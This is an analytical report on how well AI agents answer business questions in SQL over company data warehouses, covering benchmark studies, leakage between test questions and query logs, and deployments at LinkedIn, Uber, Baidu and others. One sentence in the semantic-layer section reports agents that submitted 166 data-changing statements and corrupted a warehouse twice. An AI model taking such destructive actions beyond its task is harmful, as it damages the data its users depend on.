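The questions are about sales and marketing data that hundreds of people at the company query every day. The team took the questions from dashboards, business reviews and requests to analysts. Forty are about marketing events and campaigns, 22 about accounts and product use, 21 about deals in progress, 17 about existing customers and seven about sales operations. Each has one right answer, usually a number or a date. The team found it by running a correct query on a frozen copy of the data warehouse and comparing the result with the dashboard the business already trusts.

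In every run, the agent had the same read-only tool for querying the warehouse and the same limit on steps. A program graded the answers. Counts had to match exactly, but amounts could be off by up to half a per cent. Refusals and wrong numbers both counted as misses.

### The conference that influenced too much

One question was how much sales pipeline a conference influenced. Pipeline is the total value of the deals a company's salespeople are working on. Given only the table definitions, the agent wrote a tidy query and returned 4.4 times the right amount.

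The marketing staff know three rules that the tables don't contain. They count each customer company once, however many of its people came. They count only deals that started after the event, and only people who actually attended. Some invented figures show how much the rules matter:

| Company | Registered | Attended | Deal opened before the event | Deal opened after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 people | 2 people | 30,000 | 50,000 |
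| Birch | 1 person | nobody | none | 60,000 |

A query that joins the registrations to the deals returns one row for every combination of person and deal, so Alder's deals count twice and the total comes to 220,000. Leaving out people who stayed away brings it down to 160,000, and then leaving out the older deal brings it to 100,000. Counting Alder once gives the right answer, 50,000.

An analyst who had answered the question before would have left a query like this in the log:

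```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM deals
WHERE opened_on > '2026-06-10'
  AND account_id IN (SELECT account_id
                     FROM registrations
                     WHERE attended = TRUE);
```

The query applies all three rules. The date condition drops the older deal, the `attended` condition drops Birch, and `IN` only checks whether a company is on the list, so each deal counts once. A good description of the `attended` column would explain that it records who came, but not that marketing leaves out everyone else.

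### Descriptions and past queries compared

Sikaria's team tested eight set-ups with the same model. Five described the data, and they scored between 31.8% and 43.9%. The other three gave the agent past SQL in some form and scored between 70.1% and 83.2%. The team reports the 61 questions that need a join, meaning a query that connects several tables, separately:

| Context | All 107 questions | 61 questions with a join |
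|---|---|---|
| Table definitions only | 32% | 11% |
| Documentation, hand-written semantic views or an ontology | at most 44% | at most 18% |
| Metric definitions mined from past queries | 83% | 82% |

Semantic views are stored descriptions of tables, the links between them and the company's metrics, and an ontology is a formal map of business concepts and how they relate.

The percentages imply that with the best descriptive set-up, the agent answered 47 questions correctly, at most 11 of them with a join. It therefore solved at least 36 of the 46 questions without a join (78%). With the mined definitions, it solved about 39 of those 46, so descriptions were nearly as good on single-table questions. Almost the whole difference comes from joins, where a wrong key or a repeated row changes the total without causing an error.

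The form of the rule also mattered. The agent scored 84% when the team gave it the metrics as SQL and 75% when it gave the same logic in English sentences. The entire difference came from questions with a join. This fits the failures on EntSQL and BEAVER, where models were often given the right rule and still wrote the wrong query. A rule written in SQL has already been translated into code, which is the step where those models fail. It also names the exact columns, which matters because companies seldom record how their tables connect. The Amazon system in *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* relies on this by learning from past queries. Experts preferred its queries to those of a simpler search method 70% of the time, although a preferred query can still be wrong.

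The descriptive set-ups may have been weaker than they needed to be. Software wrote all the context except the semantic views and the ontology, so the documentation score is weak evidence of how the agent would do with documents an experienced analyst had written carefully. Sikaria puts the work on the hand-built set-ups at about 160 hours.

### Could the log have contained the answers?

Some of the test questions came from requests that analysts had already handled, and the context came mainly from the log of queries those analysts had run. For many of the 107 questions, the log may therefore have held the query that answers it, or the same query for an earlier quarter. Dashboards may create the same overlap, since some questions came from them and Sikaria recommends mining them too. The team describes freezing the warehouse and hiding the answers from the agent, but not removing matching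 queries from the log.

If the matching queries were there, the agent only had to find the right one and run it. That is useful in a company where people keep asking the same questions, and the 83% may be realistic there. It would be a poor guide to how well the agent answers new questions.

Tuning context to a test is a known problem in other work too. An agent described in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) scored 94.15% on Spider 2.0-snow with a hand-curated map of the databases. According to the paper, the main remaining challenge is to keep that map from overfitting to the test questions.

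An Amazon team was more careful about this in *Beyond the Harness*, which also covers an internal test on a large online retailer's warehouse. For each test question, the team removed the query under test from the collection of past queries. A program then condensed each table's remaining queries into a reference card of typical joins, filters and SQL fragments. On 102 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 25.5% with handwritten table documentation and 33.3% with the cards. In both cases the model could also look up raw past queries.

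This eight-point gain is small enough to be chance. The cards' advantage looks real in a larger sample of 517 queries, which the team scored by how closely the structure of the SQL matched the original. There the cards scored 0.550 against 0.490, where 1 is a perfect match. On BEAVER, however, cards and raw past queries scored about the same, at 6.67% and 6.33%.

Removing the matching queries can't be the only reason these gains are so much smaller than Sikaria's 51 points. The retailer's queries are long, with about seven intermediate steps each, and the model had one attempt and no chance to explore. The comparison was also between two kinds of context, rather than context and no context. But no experiment that removed matching queries has produced a gain from past queries close to Sikaria's.

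### Anthropic's opposite result

Anthropic (2026) tested whether past queries helped the Claude-based agent that answers its staff's business questions. The team let the agent search thousands of SQL files from dashboards, notebooks and data pipelines, and checked that it read them before every answer. Accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. The files contained the answers to about 80% of the questions the agent got wrong, but the agent was no more likely to get a question right when its answer was in the files.

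Anthropic's team also had a model write metric definitions from raw tables and query logs, an approach that seems similar to Sikaria's winning set-up. The definitions looked plausible but reproduced the ambiguities they were meant to remove, and the agent did worse with them than with a smaller set that people maintained. The team succeeded by distilling the old queries into reference documents for each business area, with instructions on which source to consult first. In Anthropic's tests, accuracy was never above 21% without these documents and instructions and consistently above 95% with them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results too, since it sells the model and the tool that uses such instructions.

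The two results are compatible if accuracy depends on how easily the agent finds the right precedent. After a text search through thousands of files, the agent must still decide which of several similar queries applies. Sikaria's system had already turned the log into named metrics and checked them against the warehouse. Atlan may also have fewer rival definitions of the same metric than Anthropic does. Another explanation, less favorable to Sikaria's result, is that its questions matched the logged queries more closely. Rerunning Sikaria's test without the matching queries would show how much this contributed.

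### Separating the content from its delivery

Most such comparisons change several things at once, because a system with added context usually has new text, new tools for finding it and sometimes ready-made queries. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, separates these changes on DABStep, a benchmark from the payments company Adyen and the AI platform Hugging Face.

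DABStep has 138,236 card transactions and a table of fee rules. The difficulty lies in a convention. An empty cell in the fee table means that the rule applies to every value. An agent that reads it as "unknown" calculates a clean but wrong fee. Ye wrote the conventions from the benchmark's manual into a structured file, in plain language and as SQL. For the card brand, the SQL is:

```sql
f.card_scheme IS NULL OR f.card_scheme = p.card_scheme
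```

Four language models then worked on the tasks in four conditions:

1. They had only the schema.
2. They had the tools for looking up rules, but Ye had emptied every description, so each lookup returned nothing useful.
3. They had the same tools and the full file.
4. They had the manual pasted into the prompt.

On the 332 hard tasks, the four models scored between 13.9% and 37.0% with the schema alone and between 55.1% and 77.4% with the full file. The empty tools added at most five points for the two cheaper models and 14 to 15 for the two stronger ones, perhaps because the tools steer an agent to the relevant tables. Filling in the text added another 26 to 36 points, more than the empty tools added for any model.

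The models did much worse with the pasted manual than with the file, although both held the same knowledge. With the file, they included all six conditions of the fee rule in 39% to 98% of the queries that needed them, compared with 3% to 9% with the manual. Ye's explanation is that the models could find each rule in the file with one lookup, but had to pick it out of 24,000 characters in the manual. The file also gave the rule as SQL, and that form may have helped too, as it did in Sikaria's experiment.

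Ye also turned the file's SQL into ready-made views, which are stored queries that an agent can use like tables. The views gave the right answer on all 176 tasks they covered, about half of the hard ones, but didn't help with the rest. The models' own queries scored 39, 37, 26 and 5 points lower than the views, from the weakest model to the strongest. For a strong model, a written rule is now nearly as good as a ready-made query, and it also helps with questions nobody anticipated.

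Ye finished the file before running anything and says it draws only on the manual and a short guide to the data, so it is less likely to have been tuned to the questions. However, DABStep's questions are repetitive, and 294 of the 332 hard ones concern fees. On the 30 to 38 hard tasks that don't concern fees, the file had no detectable advantage over the pasted manual.

### Semantic layers

A semantic layer is a maintained set of definitions that connects business terms such as "revenue" to tables, columns and calculations. Dave and colleagues add that it can restrict which joins and filters a query may use. In the strict form, the model picks a metric and a program builds the SQL. In the looser form, the model reads the definitions as text and then writes the SQL itself.

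Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, tested the looser form for Cube, a company that sells semantic layers. They asked three models 100 questions about a sample retail database, with one attempt each. An analyst who knew the data wrote a document of about 2,200 tokens with its conventions. The stock table, for example, holds one snapshot per day, so adding up all its rows gives roughly a thousand times the real stock. These are the shares of correct answers, in per cent:

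| Model | Schema only | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5 | 67.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 | 68.7 |

A few pages of text thus raised the score by 17 to 23 points, more than any of Sikaria's descriptive set-ups did. This may be partly because the document records decisions, such as which table counts as "sales", while much documentation only explains columns. The test also favours the document, because Rumiantsau and Fokeev deliberately included questions that depend on the conventions it lists. Even with the document, almost a third of the answers were wrong.

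They also cite a study from outside the software industry, in which GPT-4 answered 60 questions about drug safety at the pharmaceutical company Bayer. It got 8.3% right with the schema alone and 78.3% with a document on the business context.

The best-known recent test of the strict form comes from dbt Labs, another vendor, which put 11 insurance questions to each model 20 times. Atlan's *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 84.1% without the semantic layer and 100% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.0% without it and 98.2% with it. Winks (2026), in *Text-to-SQL vs Semantic Layer for Self-Serve Analytics*, also on Atlan's site, gives the overall scores as 64.5% without the layer and 72.7% with it. Eleven questions are too few to support a precise figure. Rumiantsau and Fokeev focus instead on how the models failed. When the models failed with the semantic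 layer, they mostly declined to answer, and without it they returned confident wrong numbers. Sikaria's grading would treat the two as equally bad, so it can't show whether the hand-written semantic views had this advantage.

Good definitions also don't determine who may see or change the data. *GROUND* (2026) scores seven kinds of failure separately and reports that the tested systems differed most clearly in access control. In Ye's experiment, agents without the governed tools submitted 166 statements that would have changed the data, and they corrupted the warehouse twice. Agents with the tools submitted no such statements. A query log doesn't provide this protection, and its queries may read rows that the current user isn't allowed to see.

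### Changing the model or changing the context

Sikaria's team also swapped in an open-weight model, which scored eight points lower than the original at first but higher once both had past SQL. Context changed scores by up to 51 points, so the choice of model looks minor by comparison. Rumiantsau and Fokeev found the same with their three models, which scored within five points of one another in both conditions.

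Those three were close in ability, however. *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) compared a wider range of models on 201 questions about the data warehouse of ClickHouse, a database company. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 76.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 11 points lower but cost $1 for the whole run instead of $52. The gap was larger in Ye's test, where the strongest and weakest models using the same file were 22 points apart.

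The difference probably depends on how much work the context leaves to the model. A weaker model can copy a query that needs only a new date as well as a stronger one can, but ability matters when the context contains a rule that the model has to turn into SQL. The open-weight model's success would therefore be expected if many of Sikaria's questions had close precedents in the log.

### Whether another company would see the same gain

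Atlan had favourable conditions. Hundreds of people query its data, its analysts had left a large log of past queries, and it had trusted dashboards to check the answers against. A company with few analysts has fewer queries to mine, and one whose departments calculate revenue differently would extract every version of the calculation. A new product has no past queries. With only 107 questions, the scores also have a margin of error of several points, which is far too small to explain the gap between 44% and 83%.

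The frozen warehouse also leaves out the rule changes that LiveSQLBench tests. If the company changes a definition, the version mined from old queries stays the same until somebody updates it.

A company can use its own records to test for missing precedents and outdated rules. It would mine only the queries from before a certain date, say 1 July, and then give the agent the questions its analysts received after that date. Some of these questions will repeat earlier ones, as in normal use, and the company can score them separately from the new ones.

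## What companies report from systems in use

Several large companies have published accounts of the text-to-SQL systems they run on their own data. These accounts include information a benchmark can't provide, such as whether employees use the system again the following week. But each company chose its own measures and test questions, so their figures are hard to compare.

### LinkedIn: choosing among millions of tables

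LinkedIn opened a data chatbot to its staff in July 2024. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (Chen, Bundele and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a tool for the whole company, mainly for people who read charts but don't know the raw data. LinkedIn has millions of tables, and the same words mean different things in different teams. An employee who works on notifications and asks for the latest click-through rate wants a different number from one who works on search.

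The system therefore starts from the person asking. A program counts which employees queried which tables over three months and sorts the tables into 200 groups that tend to have the same users. Each employee is matched with the groups he or she uses most, so the chatbot can also suggest a table that only close colleagues have opened. A question then goes through five steps:

1. **Search.** A program compares the question with the descriptions of these tables and with example queries from the company's code and wiki pages. It keeps 20 tables.
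2. **Rank.** A language model scores each table from 1 to 10 and keeps seven. It then picks the relevant columns and also keeps the doubtful ones, because that way it misses fewer of the columns it needs.
3. **Write.** The model returns a query with an explanation and a list of its assumptions.
4. **Check.** The database engine checks the query without running it. Since it reports only one error at a time, a second program lists every table and column that doesn't exist.
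5. **Repair.** A model corrects syntax errors directly. An invented table usually means that the right one was missing from the prompt, so a small agent searches for it first. The system makes at most two rounds of repairs.

This takes less than a minute on average. After the launch, the team learned that people wanted help with more than new queries, so a classifier now sends each message to one of four agents, which write queries, find data, fix broken queries or answer other questions. The agents keep the conversation's context, so they can handle follow-ups such as "And the quarter before?" Users can also tick the tables they want, and a button appears in their SQL editor whenever a query fails.

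### Why LinkedIn graded from 1 to 5

Experts from ten product areas wrote 133 test questions with reference queries. For 60% of the questions they accepted more than one answer, because LinkedIn often has several suitable tables. LinkedIn's team gives two reasons for not relying on execution accuracy. It can fail a valid answer that has a different format, and it gives the same zero to a query with the wrong date range as to one that is wrong throughout. In a chat, where the user can correct a near miss, that difference matters. They used this scale instead:

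| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The query answers the question completely and correctly |
| 4 | Right tables and almost all the right columns, with a minor fault that a non-expert can easily fix |
| 3 | Right tables and most of the right columns, but with gaps that take real effort or expertise to find and fix |
| 2 | Right tables, but nearly all the columns are wrong |
| 1 | Completely wrong |

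The team gives a wrong date filter as an example of a fault that still earns a 4. If the chatbot answered the shop owner's question about last quarter's active customers with figures for April to June, it would return 1 instead of 2. Someone who reads the query can easily fix the dates, but an owner who sees only the number has no sign of the error.

Product experts rated 124 of the chatbot's answers. They gave 53% a score of 4 or 5, and 77% at least a 3. LinkedIn describes the 53% as correct or close to correct, so the fully correct share must be lower. The most common fault was a wrong filter, in 24% of the answers, while only 4% had a wrong join. The chatbot can't run trial queries because it has no access to the data, and its checks don't cover whether filter values exist. Both limits probably contribute to the filter errors.

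### What each part of LinkedIn's system was worth

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system and ran the test again. In the first series they took away the company information that the system draws on, one kind after another:

| What the system had | Answers scoring 4 or 5 | Needed tables found |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 48% | 78% |
| No data on popular tables and common joins | 42% | 77% |
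| Also no notes on the business and its jargon | 49% | 76% |
| Also no example queries | 24% | 60% |
| Also no descriptions of tables and columns | 11% | 56% |
| Also no table groups, only schemas | 9% | 45% |

Example queries made the largest difference, which agrees with Sikaria's results at Atlan. The paper doesn't mention removing examples that resemble the test questions, so some of the gain may come from overlap. Notes on the business seemed to lower the score, which rose from 42% to 49% when the team removed them, but that is about nine questions in a single run and could be chance. GPT-4o both wrote and graded the answers in this experiment, but the 48% it gave is close to the 53% that experts gave a slightly different version.

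In the second series the team kept all the information and removed the ranking, checking and repair steps. The share of queries that passed the database's check fell from 96% to 66%, but the share of good answers fell only from 48% to 46%. The extra steps had turned many queries with visible errors into queries that would run, but few of those were right. The steps were also of little use when schemas were the only information, as the full system scored 9% and a plain search followed by one query scored 16%.

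These scores come from models released in 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. The team tried making the model plan its query in stages, but this produced needlessly nested SQL and lowered the scores.

### Who kept using it

LinkedIn reports that more than 300 people use its chatbot each week. About 20% of one week's users, or roughly 60 people, return the next week. The rest may need data only occasionally, or they may have been disappointed, and the return rate doesn't show which. In 33% of chat sessions, users pasted code from the chatbot into their SQL editor.

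In a survey, 39% of users rated the chatbot's queries as very good or excellent, and 95% rated them at least "passes", meaning the query needs some changes. Users have to be able to read a query to judge whether it needs changes. People who had tried the chatbot and given up were probably less likely to respond.

### Uber: letting the user confirm the tables

Uber's QueryGPT began at an internal hackathon in May 2023. The first version found tables and example queries by text similarity, and its accuracy declined as the company added more tables (Khune, Busch and Johnson, *QueryGPT*, 2024). In the later version, one model assigns the question to a business area, such as advertising or trips, for which staff have collected suitable tables and queries. A second model proposes tables, and the user confirms or changes the list, a step Uber added after users complained about wrong tables. A third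 model removes columns the question doesn't need, and then the system writes the SQL.

To test it, the team took real questions from the system's logs and wrote the correct query for each. They track several signals for every question:

- whether the system identified the right business area
- how many of the needed tables it found, as a score from 0 to 1
- whether the query runs
- whether it returns any rows
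- how similar it is to the correct query, in a language model's judgement

Uber checks whether a query returns any rows, which catches a mistake that LinkedIn's checks would miss. QueryGPT sometimes filters for trips with the status "Finished" when the stored value is "Completed", so the query runs but returns nothing. Uber can also test SQL generation alone by giving QueryGPT the correct business area and tables (an oracle setting). Repeated runs of an unchanged system differed by about 5%, so Uber puts little weight on changes of that size.

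According to LinkedIn's paper, Uber reported a 50% overlap with the correct tables on its own test set. That figure is doubtful because the text of Uber's post gives no overall result and mentions 0.5 only in an example of how the score works, though the number may come from one of the post's charts. In the example, answering a question about trips cancelled by drivers in Los Angeles requires a table of trip states and a table of cities. The system picks the cities table and one that seems to hold food deliveries. It scores 0.5, although any query on those two tables would give a useless answer.

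Uber roughly estimates that a query takes 10 minutes to write by hand and 3 minutes with QueryGPT. These figures don't come from a comparison of people working with and without the tool. In a limited release to operations and support teams, QueryGPT had about 300 users a day, and about 78% of them said it saved time.

### Baidu: a form in place of SQL

Baidu, the Chinese search company, took the writing of SQL away from the language model. Lian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoeusBI*, describe a system that thousands of its employees use every day. In one of Baidu's business lines, 90.8% of the reference queries contain a join. The system tries to remove the joins before anyone asks a question. Applied to the shop, it would work like this:

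1. A model reads the schema and any company documents and writes views. One of these stored queries would combine customers with their orders.
2. Experts add ready-made calculations for figures that the model tends to get wrong. Baidu's example is the number of daily users, where models forget `DISTINCT`. The shop's would be `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)`, under the name "active customers".
3. When the owner asks a question, a search picks one view and then the columns it needs.
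4. The model fills in a kind of form: the figure wanted, the period, any filters and any comparison with an earlier period.
5. An ordinary program turns the form into SQL for whichever database product the company uses.

If the owner then asks "And the quarter before?", the model changes only the period on the form. This resembles the strict kind of semantic layer, except that a model writes most of the definitions.

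Lian and colleagues tested the views separately by giving them to DIN-SQL, running on DeepSeek-R1. Execution accuracy rose from 6.03% to 23.49% on the business line with all the joins, but only from 61.67% to 63.40% on BIRD's development questions.

For the whole system, Baidu uses a more lenient measure it calls useful execution accuracy. A program first compares results with those of the gold query. Three database administrators then review the answers it marked wrong, and an answer counts as right if two of them think it meets the user's need. For example, a user who asks for yesterday's interaction figures may be happy with clicks and comments, although the gold query lists eight measures. The administrators don't review the answers that matched, so a query that matched by chance still counts as correct, and the review can only raise the score.

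These are the results on production questions, in per cent, with BIRD's development set for comparison:

| System | BIRD (execution accuracy) | Baidu, 171 single questions (useful) | Baidu, 144 questions in dialogues (useful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIN-SQL with DeepSeek-V3 | 59.71 | 28.7 | 16.0 |
| MAC-SQL with DeepSeek-V3 | 60.10 | 59.1 | 43.8 |
| XiYan-SQL | 73.34 | 42.7 | 28.5 |
| CoeusBI with DeepSeek-V3 | 71.4 | 86.5 | 83.3 |

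XiYan-SQL beat Baidu's system on BIRD but scored about half as much as that system on Baidu's own questions. The second comparison favours Baidu, whose system had the company's database views and jargon built in. Baidu's designers also had to adapt the other systems to handle dialogues.

In live use, the system produces and runs a query for 95.3% of questions. This figure does not measure whether the answers are right. Experts answer the other 4.7%, and the system uses their queries to improve its views.

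Baidu also compared the machine-written views with views from three data analysts, on one small BIRD database. The analysts took about eight hours, and the models took between half a minute and two minutes. Accuracy averaged 80.4% with the best machine-written views and 78.1% with the analysts' views. This result differs from Anthropic's experience with metric definitions written by a model, possibly because a small public database has few competing definitions for a model to mix up.

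### Other accounts from 2026

The other companies also rely on their analysts' past work. Meta's agent started as one data scientist's prototype, based on the idea that data scientists keep getting similar questions and work with a familiar set of tables (Meta, 2026). ZenML's *Building an Autonomous AI Analytics Agent for Enterprise Data Analysis* (2026), a summary of Meta's account, reports that in 88% of cases, Meta's data scientists queried tables they had used in the previous 90 days. An agent with access to a person's query history therefore has a short list of likely tables, much like LinkedIn's table groups. Within six months, 77% of Meta's data scientists and engineers had used the agent.

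Pinterest had more than 100,000 analytical tables, and searching them by keyword wasn't enough. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Unified Context-Intent Embeddings for Scalable Text-to-SQL* (2026), the company describes old queries as the business questions they answered and matches new questions against those descriptions. Within two months, 40% of its analysts were using the agent, which had ten times the usage of the next most popular agent.

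At OpenAI, Xu and colleagues found that schemas and old queries left out much of what a table means, so their agent also reads the code that produces each table. That code can show, for instance, that a table counts only visits to ChatGPT itself. The agent searches internal messages and documents too. When someone asked why use of one feature had dropped in December, it found that a logging fault had undercounted usage since 13 November. A correct query alone would have shown a convincing decline without revealing the fault. The agent can also save corrections from users. In the company's example, the agent was still working on a question about daily users of image generation after 22 minutes without this memory, but took 1 minute 22 seconds with it.

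OpenAI's tests compare both the SQL and its result with a reference, and a model grades the differences, so an answer with an extra column can still pass. The company hasn't published the scores. The 3,500 users mentioned in its post are users of the whole data platform, not just the agent. VentureBeat, which interviewed the head of the team, reports that two engineers built the agent in three months and that thousands of employees use it every day.

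### What the measures can and can't tell

Only a few of these companies report accuracy, and they define it differently. The table gives the main figures from the four most detailed accounts.

| Company | Accuracy | Use | Time saved or satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2024 | no overall figure in the text | about 300 users a day | 78% say it saves time |
| LinkedIn, 2025 | 53% of answers correct or close to it | over 300 users a week | 39% rate its queries very good or excellent |
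| OpenAI, 2026 | none published | thousands of users a day | single examples |
| Baidu, 2026 | 83% to 87% "useful" | thousands of users a day | 56% less time per query |

**Accuracy.** LinkedIn's 53% and Baidu's 87% differ partly because the companies score answers differently. LinkedIn can count an answer with the wrong date range as a success, while Baidu accepts answers that give only some of the requested figures. Task difficulty also matters. *Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization* (Singh, 2026), from the vendor CoreOps AI, reports 94.3% correct values for an inventory system that has only 17 tables and writes Python instead of SQL. Two-thirds of the questions were similar enough to earlier ones for the system to reuse past work.

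High usage shows that people find a tool convenient. It is weak evidence that the answers are right, because wrong answers only make people stop using the tool if they notice them.

**Edits.** Whether users accept or change a query is more informative, provided they can read it. ZenML's *Text-to-SQL System with RAG-Enhanced Table Selection* (2024) reports that acceptance of the first suggestion rose from 20% to over 40% in an earlier Pinterest system. A user could still accept the shop query that counts logins instead of orders, since nothing in it looks wrong.

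**Satisfaction.** Surveys mostly reach the people who stayed. They also ask for an opinion about queries whose errors the user may never have discovered.

Pinterest's earlier system made writing queries 35% faster, but Baidu has the best evidence on time saved. It randomly assigned 50 analysts to two groups for three weeks, and the group with CoeusBI finished its queries 55.7% faster on average. Lian and colleagues, who reported the trial, don't say whether the two groups' answers were equally correct. Faster queries don't help if the answers are wrong, and analysts are better than most employees at spotting wrong answers.

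### The errors nobody has counted

No company in these accounts reports how often people who can't read SQL receive a wrong number and believe it. Microsoft (2026) explains on its developer blog that such errors stay hidden because a wrong result doesn't prompt anyone to act, whereas if a query deletes a table, somebody notices and restores a backup.

Baidu's system completes 95.3% of live questions, and 83.3% to 86.5% of its test answers were useful. If live questions resembled the test questions, about one in ten would get a query that runs but doesn't give the user what they need. This is only a rough guess, because the test used DeepSeek-V3 while the live system uses a smaller model that Baidu trained itself.

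Lian and colleagues explain that such errors can arise when the system mistakes a new question for a follow-up and keeps using the previous view, where a column of the same name means something else. To guard against this, the interface shows which measures and filters the system chose, which are easier to check than SQL. A shop owner who sees "last login" beside the number 4 might realise that the system has misunderstood "active". But Baidu hasn't reported how often users catch such mistakes.

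The gap matters more as these systems spread beyond analysts. At Meta, 60% of employees who aren't data experts use data agents every week, according to ZenML's *Agentic Transformation of Enterprise Data Analytics at Scale* (2026), and agents now build 67% of new dashboards, so an error in one reaches everyone who looks at it.

A company could measure the rate of wrong answers by drawing a random sample of the answers its non-technical staff received and having analysts work out the same questions without seeing those answers. At Uber's estimate of 10 minutes per query, 200 questions would take about 33 hours. If 5% of the sampled answers were wrong, the true rate would lie between roughly 2% and 9%.

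### Systems that people stopped using

Companies rarely publish a paper about a tool they abandoned, so the published accounts lean towards success. In *Text to SQL*, Pinal Dave (2026) describes watching three companies give text-to-SQL tools to their business users. All three quietly stopped using them within a few months. This is an anecdote from someone who sells database consulting, and Dave gives no figures and doesn't name the companies.

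The same thing happened each time. In the first week, everyone was delighted. In the third, somebody noticed an odd-looking number, and an analyst found that the tool had used the wrong table. By the fourth, people were asking the analyst again, because they expected to need the analyst's check anyway.

Dave's explanation is that a tool with 95% correct answers is of little use if nobody can tell which 5% are wrong. The 95% is illustrative, but it is close to the 94.3% that Singh measured. At Singh's rate, about 580 of the 10,247 questions in his three months of logs would have had a wrong or missing answer. If Uber's tool saves seven minutes per query, as the company estimates, a check that takes longer than that wipes out the saving.

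The argument is too strong for some uses. Someone who wants a rough idea of which region sells most can accept an occasional error, and an analyst can often check a draft query faster than they can write one. The argument holds best for figures used in reports or decisions.

Dave has also seen companies get value from these tools, and those companies shared three practices. They limited the tool to a set of prepared views that use one definition of revenue, agreed with the finance department. They showed the SQL and the tables behind every answer. And they gave the tool to analysts, who can correct a draft query, rather than to executives. The last practice makes errors easier to catch but gives up much of the original aim of helping people who can't write SQL.

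## Does a benchmark score predict performance in a company?

Public benchmark scores are free, while testing a system on a company's own data takes expert time, so it matters how much a company can learn from the scores alone. Researchers and vendors disagree about how much that is.

Lei and colleagues are the most optimistic that a benchmark can predict performance in a company. They built Spider 2.0 because high scores on Spider and BIRD showed little about how well a system would do company work, and they call progress on it "crucial steps" towards agents for real companies. Their best argument is that wide schemas, several dialects and long queries occur in most large companies, so a system that handles them on public data should handle them elsewhere. Results on BEAVER give this some support, because ReFoRCE beat DIN-SQL and DAIL-SQL on BEAVER's private data as well as on Spider 2.0,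 although its own scores were far lower on BEAVER.

Emergence AI's *Towards Super-Human Data Intelligence* argues that very high accuracy on BIRD is necessary but not sufficient for automating business reporting. A system that fails on clear questions about small databases is unlikely to manage vague questions about large ones. BIRD also doesn't test whether a system knows what a company's key figures mean.

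Systems with similar benchmark scores can differ in accuracy, as Emergence AI's own experiment shows. The company compared an elaborate system, which plans, criticises and revises each query, with a single pass by a reasoning model. Both seemed to get about the same number of BIRD questions right, but on inspection about 10% of the reasoning model's cases had matched the answer key by luck, for instance by repeating an annotator's mistake. The company also says its elaborate system got every question right once it excluded the faulty ones, but that claim is close to circular because the company used its own analysis of the failures to decide which questions were faulty.

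A system doesn't need a top benchmark score to perform well in a company. Baidu's CoeusBI scored slightly lower than XiYan-SQL on BIRD but, with the company's definitions built in, did far better on Baidu's own questions.

Jin and Zhu warn that a company choosing by the BIRD leaderboard may pick the wrong system, because the ranking changed when they corrected the answer key. A better key would resolve this objection, but the next one would remain even with a perfect key.

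Wenz and colleagues argue that companies must test models on their own schemas, vocabulary and typical queries before deploying them, because public data won't teach a model terms like MIT's "J-term". Brown of ClickHouse agrees that no model is best for everyone, and adds that public tests become less useful as models memorise them. Brown's team gave 28 models the first 60% of Spider questions and asked them to complete the rest. On the development set, the highest-scoring model's completions had a word similarity of 0.89 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect copy. On ClickHouse's unpublished questions, the average was 0.06. Both groups offer free tools for building custom tests, so they have some interest in the conclusion.

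dbt Labs changed its mind about rankings. It began its own test, ADE-bench, to find out which model does analytical work best, and later concluded that the biggest gains would come from better context. The company sells a semantic layer, but Sikaria's results at Atlan and Ye's on card fees point the same way. If context matters that much, a public score measures a model without the thing that will most affect its accuracy.

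### The study that would settle it

The best evidence would come from ranking the same systems on public tests and on several companies' private questions. No published study appears to have done this for text-to-SQL.

Such a study might test ten systems at five companies, with expert-checked answers for both the public benchmark and the companies' own questions. Each system would need the same access to each company's documents. The most useful result would be the number of points a company loses by choosing the system that scores highest on the public benchmark instead of the one that does best on its own questions. Leaderboards would be a good guide if the loss were one or two points at every company, and a poor one if it were 15 or 20.

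Of the three outside systems Baidu tested, XiYan-SQL had the best BIRD score but was 16 points behind MAC-SQL on Baidu's single questions. The experiment covered only one company and three systems, so the gap could be very different elsewhere.

The software company SAP has made the comparison on a larger scale for a different task, predicting one column of a table from the others. *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks* (Kim, Schambach and colleagues, 2026) compared several prediction models on 260 public tasks and 557 tasks from SAP's internal collection, and the rankings differed between the two. Models that led on the public tasks, such as TabPFN-2.5, did worse on the company tasks than an untuned random forest, a much older method. ConTextTab, which is built to handle text, did well on the company tasks and slightly worse than the leaders on the public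 ones.

The probable reason is that public tables contain mostly numbers, while company tables contain mostly text and codes. A material number such as "1000023" may stand for a turbine at one customer and a cardboard box at another. One of the study's lead authors also helped to develop ConTextTab, and all the company tasks come from a single source. It's also unclear how far the result applies to text-to-SQL, which uses language models that handle text well. But the result shows that a public ranking can mislead even when it is based on hundreds of tasks.

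Large differences between models' benchmark scores probably carry over to a company's own data. On ClickHouse's 201 questions, the vendors' strongest class of model took all the top ten places. Within that class the choice was less obvious. DeepSeek V4 Pro came second, two points behind Claude Fable 5.1, at less than a quarter of the cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best on questions about single wide tables but lost five points on those that required joining customer records. A company could reasonably use public scores to draw up a shortlist, then test which system suits its own data.

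Privacy is the main obstacle to a study across companies. Serrao, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) at the marketing firm Merkle needed approval for every client query they used in *BADGER*, which limited them to 150, and they keep those queries secret. But companies could take part without sharing their data if each ran the same set of systems internally and published only the scores.

### What a readiness test needs

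To judge whether a system is ready, a company needs test questions that resemble its staff's in both wording and mix of question types. In Sikaria's test, where 57% of the questions needed a join, the best set-up without past queries scored 44%. In a company where only a fifth of the questions need one, the same set-up would score about 66%. *A Demonstration of SQLyzr* (2026) describes a benchmark whose questions match the distribution of queries in a log of real SQL use. A company can build a similar set from its own log.

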